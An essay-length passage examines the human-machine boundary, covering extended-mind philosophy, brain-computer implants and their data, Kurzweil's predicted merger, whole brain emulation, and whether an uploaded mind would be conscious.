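Drawing the boundary between human and machine by material gives consistent but strange results. By that standard, a woman with a titanium hip is more of a machine than a woman who lets software choose her career. If the boundary depends on location, a pacemaker belongs to the human because it is inside the body, and a phone belongs to the machine because it is outside. Judging by control reverses this, since a person can put down a phone but cannot tell a pacemaker to skip a beat. A software assistant also stays outside the body, yet it takes over more of a person's thinking than any of the implants.

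A person can also easily keep control in name only. A manager who reviews a hundred drafted decisions a day and rejects two is formally in charge of all of them. A better test of control is whether the outcome would have changed if she had thought differently about the case, and for most of the hundred it probably would not have.

### A sentence with two sources

The speech implant is the hardest case to classify. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who is paralysed and can no longer speak clearly. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to talk, a program estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models then find the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. He communicated nearly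 two million words this way, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

By his own strict ratings, the system got 53 per cent of his sentences exactly right. He corrected another 13 per cent on screen and marked 26 per cent as mostly correct, including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Mistakes like this are hard for a listener to spot because the software looks for likely English, which tends to make even its errors fluent.

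Much of the wording comes from the language models. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used no language model to decode the brain signals of a person with ALS and got 23.8 per cent of the characters wrong. If those errors were spread randomly, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be correct. But language models are not enough on their own. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports that the best results came from choosing between candidate sentences by both their plausibility as English and their closeness to the sounds in the neural signal.

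The man is still the author of his sentences in the sense that matters most, because the screen would have shown something else if he had tried to say something else, and because he knows what he meant well enough to notice that "killer whales" was a mistake. Neither is reliably true of a person whose assistant drafts her decisions.

### The extended mind

Philosophers had asked whether a device could be part of someone's mind long before such implants existed. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that even tools outside the skull can be. (Andy Clark is a philosopher of cognitive science, and David Chalmers is the philosopher who later formalised the intelligence explosion.)

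Clark and Chalmers began with the video game Tetris, in which the player has to decide whether a falling block will fit a gap. Rotating the block mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on screen by pressing a button takes about a third of that, so good players use the button to find out whether the block fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a neural implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same work. This led them to the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would count as part of thinking inside the head.

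Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument runs:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was there to guide her when she needed it.
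2. The notebook guides Otto in the same way.
3. Whether something counts as a belief depends on what it does, and its location makes no difference.
4. So Otto also believed the address before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote the entry because he had once accepted it as true, although they were unsure whether that condition was necessary. Because of these conditions, their argument does not make every library part of every reader's mind.

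As the philosopher Wheeler explains, the claim is that the physical machinery of thought sometimes includes things outside the body. This is much stronger than saying that people think better with tools, which nobody denies.

Critics reply that Clark and Chalmers have confused the two. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that a tool does not become part of a mind by being coupled to it, however closely. They joke that, by Clark's reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four when a mathematician uses it. In their view, the notebook helps Otto form a belief, but the belief exists only in his head, and only after he has read the page. They add that ink marks have meaning only because people agree on how to read them, whereas brain states have meaning of their own.

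The pencil is not a fair example, since Clark and Chalmers rely on what the notebook does for Otto, not on his holding it. But the third premise is open to doubt. To apply the parity principle, people imagine an outside process inside the head and then judge it. A critic can run the test the other way, by imagining Inga's stored memory on paper and concluding that it was never a belief until she recalled it. Which direction seems natural depends on whether one already thinks that minds can extend. Requiring mental states to have meaning of their own does not help either. In a doctoral thesis on the dispute, O'Regan argues that this requirement cannot settle whether the notebook is part of Otto's thinking or merely enables it, and that the debate has stalled as a result. O'Regan proposes looking for a different mark of the mental.

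An AI assistant comes closest to meeting Otto's conditions when its user carries it everywhere and never questions it, which is also when she does the least thinking. By Clark and Chalmers's standard her mind would be growing, but an observer might say she was letting the assistant think for her. Their last condition, which they were unsure about, would resolve this conflict by requiring that she consciously accepted the information in the past. A record of her own decisions could then be part of her mind, but a new recommendation could not, because she has never accepted it.

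### Cyborgs, categories and bodies

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark extended the argument to the whole species. A cyborg is a combination of organism and machine, and Clark thinks a person can be one without an implant. He argues that human brains have always been unusually good at building tools into their routines, from spoken words to pen and paper, so people have always been cyborgs. If Clark is right, the merger Kurzweil predicts would be a change of degree. But the same reasoning makes "cyborg" a poor guide to whether a particular change is large or welcome, because the word then covers the use of a shopping list as well as a brain implant.

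In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), Donna Haraway, a historian of science and feminist theorist, argued that science and technology had already blurred the lines between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical. The cyborg fits on neither side of these lines, and Haraway used it to attack the idea that categories such as "woman" rest on a fixed natural essence. She wanted feminists to form alliances around shared aims instead. She was not celebrating the technology, and she pointed out that the cyborg was a product of military research. Her argument suggests that there may be no single true boundary, and that people draw boundaries for particular purposes. A surgeon can reasonably draw the line in a different place from a court deciding who is responsible for an AI assistant's advice.

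The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles accepted much of this but thought engineers misunderstood the merger. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she traced how researchers after the Second World War came to define information as a pattern independent of any material. This definition was useful for designing telephone networks, but applying it to people encouraged the belief that the mind is also a pattern and the body only its temporary container. Hayles objected that information always exists in some physical medium, and that human thought developed in a particular kind of body and still depends on it.

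Kurzweil could accept that a mind needs a physical medium but deny that it has to be the human body. Hayles's criticism is therefore strongest where the details of the body affect the thinking, and speech implants provide a small example. The implant in the man with ALS detects his attempts to move his lips and tongue, not ready-made sentences. When he switched from voicing the words to mouthing them silently, he spoke faster, but accuracy in tests fell from over 99 per cent to 96.5. Paradromics, an American implant company, has found distinct patterns for speech that a person only imagines, so later devices may depend less on the muscles, although they would still depend on a brain that had learned to talk by using them.

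### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil, quoted in PC Gamer, expects brain-computer interfaces to be nanorobots that enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. He expects them to connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain involved in language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. He writes that by then the artificial part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, on the way to the millionfold gain he predicts for 2045.

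Ray Kurzweil gave Noema an example in which he sees Google co-founder Larry Page coming towards him and wants to say something clever. His neocortex has about 300 million modules for recognising patterns, but he needs a billion within two seconds, so he borrows the rest from the cloud. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he compares this to using a phone without having to type. The thoughts would simply appear, and thinking would feel the same as it does now.

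Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase takes ten doublings. Kurzweil says the cloud doubles in speed every year for the same money, so ten years would be enough if the link existed by 2035. This calculation treats computing capacity as intelligence, which Thorstad disputes. It also assumes that the link can read a person's thoughts in detail and write new ones back.

### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

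Few people have received a long-term brain-computer implant. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a review that counted 67 people in trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has since implanted its device in more than 30 others. The implant is still experimental, but in November 2026 the FDA approved a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

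The leading devices differ mainly in how far they go into the brain. BrainGate, a university research programme, uses Utah arrays, which are small grids of silicon needles. Neuralink's robot inserts flexible threads into the brain. Synchron passes a mesh tube called the Stentrode through a vein until it lies beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull.

| Device | People | Electrodes | Speed | Longest use |
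|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | At least 15 | 256 in the speech user | 56 words a minute; 2.9 bits a second with a cursor | 7.3 years |
| Neuralink N1 | More than 30 | 1,024 | 8 bits a second with a cursor (2024) | Almost 3 years |
| Synchron Stentrode | 9 in two published trials | 16 | Simple selections | 1 year in published data |
| Paradromics Connexus | At least 1 | Over 1,600 with linked modules | Live conversation, no rate published | 6 months |

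Bits per second measure how quickly a user can pick the right target out of many. The BrainGate durability figure comes from *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026), which found that most arrays in 14 people kept picking up intended movements. Neuralink's electrode count comes from *Neuralink Has 1,024 Electrodes and 21 Patients* (Mehta, 2026), and *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports on one of the two Stentrode trials. Paradromics also advertises more than 200 bits a second, but it announced that figure before anyone had a long-term implant, and its record of four years of stable signals comes from two sheep.

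These speeds are a large improvement for people who cannot speak. The man with ALS managed fewer than seven words a minute by his previous methods. But they would slow down everyone else. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts ordinary conversation at 160 words a minute and typing on a phone at 36. Electrodes laid on the brain's surface have reached 78 words a minute, but with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and about a quarter of the words wrong, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

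The safety record is good but short. BrainGate's 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events between 2004 and 2021, or about two per person per year. Half were skin irritation around the incision or the socket on the scalp, and six were serious. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* reports no deaths or permanent disabilities from these implants, but zero cases in 14 people is statistically compatible with a true risk of almost one in five. For electrodes placed under the skull but on the brain's surface, the paper gives a 1 to 3 per cent risk of infection and an up to 4 per cent risk of bleeding that causes symptoms. Someone with no other way to talk may accept these risks, but they are hard to justify for a healthy person who can use a phone instead.

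Implants can also stop being useful without breaking. A Dutch woman with ALS used one at home for almost seven years, and Xing and colleagues note that for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. After seven and a half years, her control of the implant became too unreliable for her to continue, although nobody found a fault in the device.

### The gap in neurons

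A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, so it would record about one neuron in 84 million if each electrode picked up one, or one in 8.4 million if each picked up ten.

Closing the larger gap would require doubling the number of electrodes about 26 times. The first BrainGate patient received 96 electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 in 2024, so the number doubled about every six years. At that pace, closing the gap would take more than 150 years. To close it by the end of the 2030s, engineers would have to double the number every six months.

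Kurzweil can fairly answer that a useful link doesn't need every neuron. Decoding speech takes only 256 electrodes because the commands for the mouth pass through a small, orderly patch of the brain. But he wants to extend abstract thought, which has no known patch of that kind. He can also answer that nanorobots would be a new technology that could improve at its own rate. That is possible, but then the progress of today's implants is not evidence for his date, and no one has built a nanorobot that can enter a living brain and record from a neuron.

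Sending information into the brain is further behind. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that speech implants are one-way and give the user no feedback through stimulation. Researchers have stimulated the brains of five people over periods of two to ten years, and could still produce sensations of touch in the person they followed longest. Producing a sensation of touch on the hand is still far from sending someone a thought, such as a clever remark for Larry Page.

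### Must people merge to keep up?

Musk expects humans and machines to become one, as Vance, in *The Merge*, reports, and has long argued that people need a fast link to AI if it is not to leave them behind. Kurzweil likewise says that AI will be an extension of people and not a competitor. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, says the company is building "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI". The reasoning behind such hopes is roughly this:

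1. AI will surpass unaided people at every important kind of thinking.
2. Those who think less well will lose their jobs, their influence and eventually control of their future.
3. A person who joined her brain to an AI would think as well as the AI.
4. So people must merge with AI to keep up.

The second premise is too simple, since children and pensioners do not lose their rights because they think more slowly than others. Laws and institutions protect them and might also protect people from machines, but nobody has tested this against a superintelligence.

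The third premise is weaker still. A faster connection between brain and computer helps only if the connection is the bottleneck. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, so a screen can deliver far more than anyone can take in. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on only about 10 bits a second, whether typing, talking or playing games. If that limit lies in the brain, an implant would not remove it.

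The biological part would then be the slow part. Kurzweil estimates that neurons run at several hundred cycles a second and digital chips at several billion, about ten million times faster. If the brain had to handle even one per cent of the steps in a task at its old speed, the merged person could never be more than a hundred times as fast as before. An AI working alone would not have this limit, so anyone competing with it would be under pressure to leave the brain out of more and more steps. Something similar happened in chess. In 2005 two amateurs working with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, and for a time a person plus a program was stronger than either alone. Today even a grandmaster adds little or nothing to the best programs.

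Kurzweil accepts that the biological share of a person's thinking will be tiny, but he doesn't see this as a loss because he thinks the artificial part will be the person too. Even if he is right, an AI would be doing nearly all the thinking, and implanting it would not guarantee that it pursued the person's aims. That would depend on how its makers had built it. An AI that shared those aims could serve the person from a data centre, and access to the person's neocortex would make an AI that didn't share them more dangerous.

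She would also find it hard to notice the difference. The man with ALS can correct his implant because he knows what he was trying to say. Someone who received an idea her own brain could never have produced would have nothing to compare it with. If it simply appeared among her thoughts, as Kurzweil hopes, she might not know there was anything to check.

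## Mind uploading: how a brain might be copied

A person who merged with a machine would still depend on a biological brain that could die. Mind uploading is supposed to remove that dependence by moving the person to a computer. Its supporters most often discuss whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the procedure in a technical roadmap that researchers still follow in outline. Whether anyone could build such an emulation is a separate question from whether it would be conscious or the same person.

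An emulation has to behave like the original for the same underlying reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the language model would probably invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none, because it would contain the structures in which the brain stored its memories.

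The procedure has six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | A brain at or just after death | A fixed brain that no longer decays | Electrical activity, and any structure that decays first |
| Scan | The preserved brain, usually in thin slices | Images of the whole brain | Damaged slices, and molecules the microscope cannot show |
| Reconstruct the wiring | The images | A map of neurons and synapses, called a connectome | Branches that software cuts off or joins to the wrong neuron |
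| Infer how each part behaves | The map, plus recordings from living brains | A strength for each synapse and a firing rule for each neuron | Individual differences that leave no visible trace |
| Simulate | The map and these rules | Neural activity that changes over time | Anything the model omits, such as hormones or learning |
| Add a body and a world | Signals from the simulated motor neurons | Movement, and sensations in return | Feedback that only the original body gave |

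Details missed at one stage can only be guessed at later. A guess based on other people's brains might produce a healthy mind, but it would not restore the original person's memories.

### Preserving the brain

The leading method for the first stage is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place, then add antifreeze and cool the brain until it becomes a glass-like solid. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded prizes for preserving a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The fixative kills living cells, so this method suits copying a brain much better than reviving one. Ordinary cryonics aims at revival, so it leaves out the fixative.

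Preservation ends all electrical activity in the brain, but that alone probably doesn't erase long-term memories. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients still have their memories when they wake. Decay is a bigger worry, because cells begin to die when blood stops flowing and few people die with a preservation team present.

A little direct evidence suggests that memory can survive deep cooling. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which roundworms kept a learned behaviour after researchers cooled them to a glassy state and revived them. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment, and nobody has replicated it independently. The experiment used no fixative, and the worm has only about 300 neurons.

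### Information-theoretic death

By ordinary medical standards, a person with a preserved brain is dead. Advocates of preservation use the information-theoretic definition of death, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed in the early 1990s. Under this definition, a person is dead only when nobody could recover, even in principle, the structure that encodes her memory and character. Doctors treated a stopped heart as death until they learned to restart it, and Merkle wanted a definition that would not change with the equipment available.

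Information about the past is lost when two different pasts lead to the same present. Suppose a woman whose brain has been preserved knew a password that ended in either 3 or 7. A good enough scanner could find the digit if her preserved brain would differ in any detail depending on which digit it was. If her brain would be identical either way, no future technology could recover the digit.

Taken literally, though, the words "in principle" make the definition too broad. Most physicists think that the laws of nature preserve information at the smallest scale, so the smoke and ash of a burnt letter still determine what it said. By the same reasoning, even a cremated person would not count as dead. The definition is useful only if "recover" means to recover with an instrument that people could build, and nobody knows exactly what such instruments could do. Memories can also disappear one at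 a time, so the definition requires a judgement about how much a person can lose before they count as dead.

A hospital therefore cannot use it today to determine whether a preserved patient is dead. The answer depends on which physical features of the brain hold memories and whether preservation keeps them.

### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores memories. Thirty-three specialised in the physical traces of memory, and the rest came from a conference on computational neuroscience. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses. They were more divided on whether someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static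 snapshot of a brain and its molecules; 46 per cent said yes and 32 per cent said no.

The respondents also estimated the chance that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but few answers were close to it, and most clustered around either 10 or 75 per cent. For a full emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory, the median was 40 per cent, rising to 62 if researchers had recorded from the animal's brain cells before preserving the brain. The memory specialists' median estimate for decoding memories was 30 per cent, compared with 50 for the others, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

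Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group replied to the invitation. The invitation did not mention preservation, so enthusiasts were less likely to be over-represented. One of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preservation. The most important limitation is that the questions assumed perfect preservation, so little can be inferred from the answers about someone who dies at home and reaches a laboratory hours later.

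A majority also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. But the usual scanning method shows very few of them.

### Scanning and tracing

To map every synapse, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that researchers can see synapses and labelled proteins together under a light microscope, but nobody has yet used it to map a whole brain at this level of detail.

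Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 microscopes about five years, and proofreading the map would cost $7–21 billion.

A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain and 1,200 times as many neurons. If imaging costs rose in proportion to volume and proofreading costs in proportion to the number of neurons, imaging would cost $600–900 billion and occupy 30,000 microscopes for ten years, and proofreading would cost $9–26 trillion. But proofreading is getting cheaper. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that with the latest software, proofreading costs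 about as much as imaging. If that held for a whole human brain, the map would cost $1.2–1.8 trillion.

The images would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Compressing them by a factor of 128, the best achieved so far, would still leave more than 15 million terabytes.

### From the worm to the mouse

Researchers have complete maps only for small animals.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Share of the brain | What models can predict |
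|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About 5,000, plus 600 electrical junctions | All | Zigzag crawling; about 20 seconds of neural activity |
| Male fruit fly | 166,700 | 124 million | All, with the nerve cord | Feeding responses and some reflexes |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% | Responses to new videos, from recordings |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | About 150 million | About a millionth | No working model |

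The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* suggests that mapping a brain's wiring is not the hard part of copying it. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes 136 of its neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Another model, which learned from recordings of 284 worms and did not use the wiring, can predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. Its developers' scaling estimate implies that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

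Progress on the fly has been faster. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a female fly's brain using a map from FlyWire, a project in which scientists and volunteers corrected software tracings of 139,255 neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties and adjusted only one number, the strength shared by all synapses. When they activated the simulated taste neurons for sugar, the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired. The team could compare 164 predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments, and 91 per cent were correct.

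The map of the male fly also includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the legs and wings. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), an announcement by MRC LMB, a British laboratory that helped lead the work. Within days of the map's publication in September, people were posting videos of virtual fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that these were not uploaded flies. The creator of one demonstration admitted that it had been trained heavily on a single track and failed on others.

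In 2025, an international project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of this kind, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new types of video. The network is useful for studying vision, but it is not an emulation because it learned from the neurons' activity rather than their wiring.

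### Why a wiring diagram is not a working model

A connectome lists which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It does not give the strength or delay of each synapse, or how readily each neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and it receives six synapses from neuron A and four from neuron B. If every synapse has a strength of 1, the neuron fires only when A and B are both active. If A's synapses have a strength of 2, A alone can make the neuron fire. The connectome is the same in both cases, but the neuron responds differently to the same input from A.

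*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) tested how much a fly's neural wiring can do on its own. The team simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly without fitting any parameters, then stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven of the pathways met the criteria the team had written down beforehand.

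Some of the failures had clear causes. In a real fly, a looming object triggers an escape signal that reaches the jump muscle partly through gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells. The connectome records only chemical synapses, so the simulated signal didn't reach the muscle until the researchers added the missing connection by hand. Simulated odours also activated 68 per cent of the cells in the fly's main memory centre, compared with the normal 5 to 10 per cent. To get a realistic response, the team had to cut one class of connection to 15 per cent of its original strength.

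Living brains also change their wiring as they learn, and they release chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are only one type of signalling molecule. When researchers stimulated its neurons one at a time and watched the others, signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict.

### Lifelike behaviour can mislead

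Minnick and colleagues also put their simulated nervous system into a virtual body, which walked around obstacles and reached 95 per cent of the odour sources. With the connections shuffled, it reached only 18 per cent. This looked like strong evidence that the navigation depended on the real wiring.

A month later, Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and found a different explanation (*The cyborg fly*, 2026). The original researchers had written a rule that slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger. The simulated brain contributed a single number, which set the strength of this rule, and shuffling the brain's connections made the number much smaller. When Muñoz Arias held this number constant, the fly found about 23 of the 32 odour sources with either real or shuffled wiring, and about 25 with its memory centre disabled. Without the rule, it did no better than a random walk.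 However, the rebuilt fly had not fully matched the original's score.

Muñoz Arias also ran the male and female connectomes in virtual bodies. Both bodies extended their mouthparts when touched with sugar and resisted a push on a leg. Neither could walk on six legs or fly stably without a controller added by engineers.

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington built a deliberately absurd example. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly.

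If an emulation of a dead woman spoke haltingly, engineers could improve its speech with a language model trained on her messages. Her family might then find it completely convincing even if the part copied from her brain contributed almost nothing. A fair test of the copy would have to ask about something she knew but never wrote down.

### Computing power

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail it must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 calculations a second if simple spiking neurons were enough. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches would take about 10^22, and including its chemistry would take about 10^25. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022, but the highest estimate is ten million times greater than that.

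More recent estimates for simple neurons are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would need between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 calculations a second and 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. A leading AI chip of 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Large AI data centres already have more chips than that, although moving signals between them quickly enough would be difficult.

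Teams have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of such chips. These simulations showed that the hardware could handle that scale, but they used simplified neurons and did not copy any person's wiring, so they did not reproduce anyone's mind. If memory depends on chemistry inside the cell, hardware powerful enough to simulate a mind is also still far in the future.

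### Where superintelligent AI could help

AI can help most with stages whose data already exist. In 2018 people needed an average of 11.2 hours to reconstruct a fly neuron by hand, whereas proofreading one with FlyWire's software took 19 minutes. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would still take about 14 million working years, so a complete map is realistic only if software does nearly all the checking. AI could also compress the images and write faster simulators. It might design a much faster microscope too, although someone would still have to build it and image a whole brain with it.

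Inferring how each part behaves is much harder to speed up, because it depends on measurements nobody has made. No one has simultaneously recorded every spike from at least 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The nearest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, and both were too slow to catch individual spikes. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in tiny areas, usually during medical treatment. No one can yet reliably infer a circuit's behaviour from its structure either.

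Zanichelli and colleagues propose recording brain activity in small animals, mapping the same animals' brains, learning from both how function follows from structure, and then applying the result to larger brains. A superintelligence might learn this relationship from less data and choose better experiments. In a fly, for example, testing each neuron's effect on every other would take almost 20 billion measurements. Only about one pair in 10,000 is directly connected, so testing just those pairs would take about two million. But researchers would have to make these measurements in living flies, and they would need human data to find out whether the same rules apply to human memory.

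Forecasts are earlier for small brains than for large ones. A summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades for people. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were more cautious. Their median date for a human emulation was 2125, with a 10 per cent chance by 2075. For the worm, their median date was 2045, the year in which Kurzweil predicts the singularity. They answered before the latest acceleration in AI research, which could make the later dates too pessimistic.

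A long wait for uploading matters less to someone whose brain is in storage, provided that an organisation keeps it cold for a century or more. But no AI, however intelligent, could recover a memory that had left no trace in the preserved tissue. To test whether memories survive preservation, researchers could teach a small animal a task, preserve its brain and build an emulation from it. They could then check whether this emulation remembered the task while one built from an untrained animal did not. Nobody has yet done this, even with a worm.

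## Would the upload be conscious, and would it be you?

Even if engineers could perfectly emulate a woman's brain, the emulation might not be conscious, and it might not be her. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a toothache. The emulation might complain of a toothache exactly as she would without feeling anything. Even if it did feel pain, it might be a new person who resembled her. Chalmers (2014) makes this point in *Mind Uploading* by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

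### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, while biological theorists hold that it requires living tissue. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle. That estimate is for computers in general, not for any particular upload.

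No instrument can detect consciousness directly, so the best-known argument for functionalism is a thought experiment. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines watching a basketball game, with the players in bright red and yellow, while someone replaces his neurons with silicon chips one at a time. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as its neuron would have done. He reasons roughly as follows:

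1. Suppose that the all-silicon system at the end has no experiences.
2. The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so behaviour and judgement never change along the way.
3. Experience must then either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.
4. It would not vanish at a single replacement, because one neuron could hardly make so great a difference.
5. It would not fade, because a rational, attentive person would then see dull pink while sincerely insisting on bright red.
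6. So the supposition is wrong, and the silicon system is conscious.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth denies that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. Some neurons, for example, appear to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, and silicon has no metabolism. Seth's longer paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adds that a chip would have to detect nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes freely through cell membranes, at an unmanageable number of places. Chalmers had already answered objections of this kind. His conclusion covers only systems that match the brain's organisation. If no chip can match a neuron, his conclusion applies to no silicon brains, but that does not make it false.

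That reply saves the argument but makes it less useful, because someone who wants to upload needs to know about the emulation that engineers can actually build, which may only approximate her neurons. But Seth's examples count most heavily against a brain that is half neurons and half chips, where the chips must exchange real chemicals with living cells. A complete emulation would only have to calculate the nitric oxide, though this might take a lot of computation.

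The choice between vanishing and fading may also leave out a possibility. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that the same pattern in anything else would not be an experience. The pattern is still brain activity when chips have replaced a few neurons, but not when they have replaced almost all of them. Somewhere in between, there is no fact about whether the thing in the skull still counts as a brain, and so no fact about whether it has the experience. The experience never becomes duller, because the overall pattern stays the same. This position is consistent for someone who already thinks that consciousness requires neurons, but it gives nobody else a reason to think so. It also has the odd implication that, partway through the operation, there would be no fact about whether a patient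 with a headache was in pain.

The case against fading depends on how well people know their own experiences. Chalmers accepts that some patients with brain damage are blind and sincerely deny it, but he says their reasoning is impaired, whereas the half-silicon man reasons perfectly well. The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Mogensen reports, replies that this assumes what Chalmers needs to prove, because if silicon does not support experience, the man's introspection is failing badly. He would then count as healthy only in the sense that he functions normally.

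John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that computers could be conscious, imagined a more frightening outcome. As chips replace his neurons, a patient notices he is going blind. He tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's panic would be a new thought, and that nothing in his head could produce it. The remaining neurons do what they did before, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. This seems right unless the mind can change while everything in the brain works as before.

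Chalmers's second thought experiment is meant to show that a silicon brain would have the same kinds of experience as the original. Surgeons give him a silicon duplicate of up to a tenth of his brain, with a switch that passes control between the duplicate and the original tissue. If silicon made red things look blue, an apple would look red, then blue, then red again as someone flipped the switch, and he would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, because the circuit sends the same signals to the rest of the brain in either position, so whatever part of the brain does the noticing would have no difference to detect.

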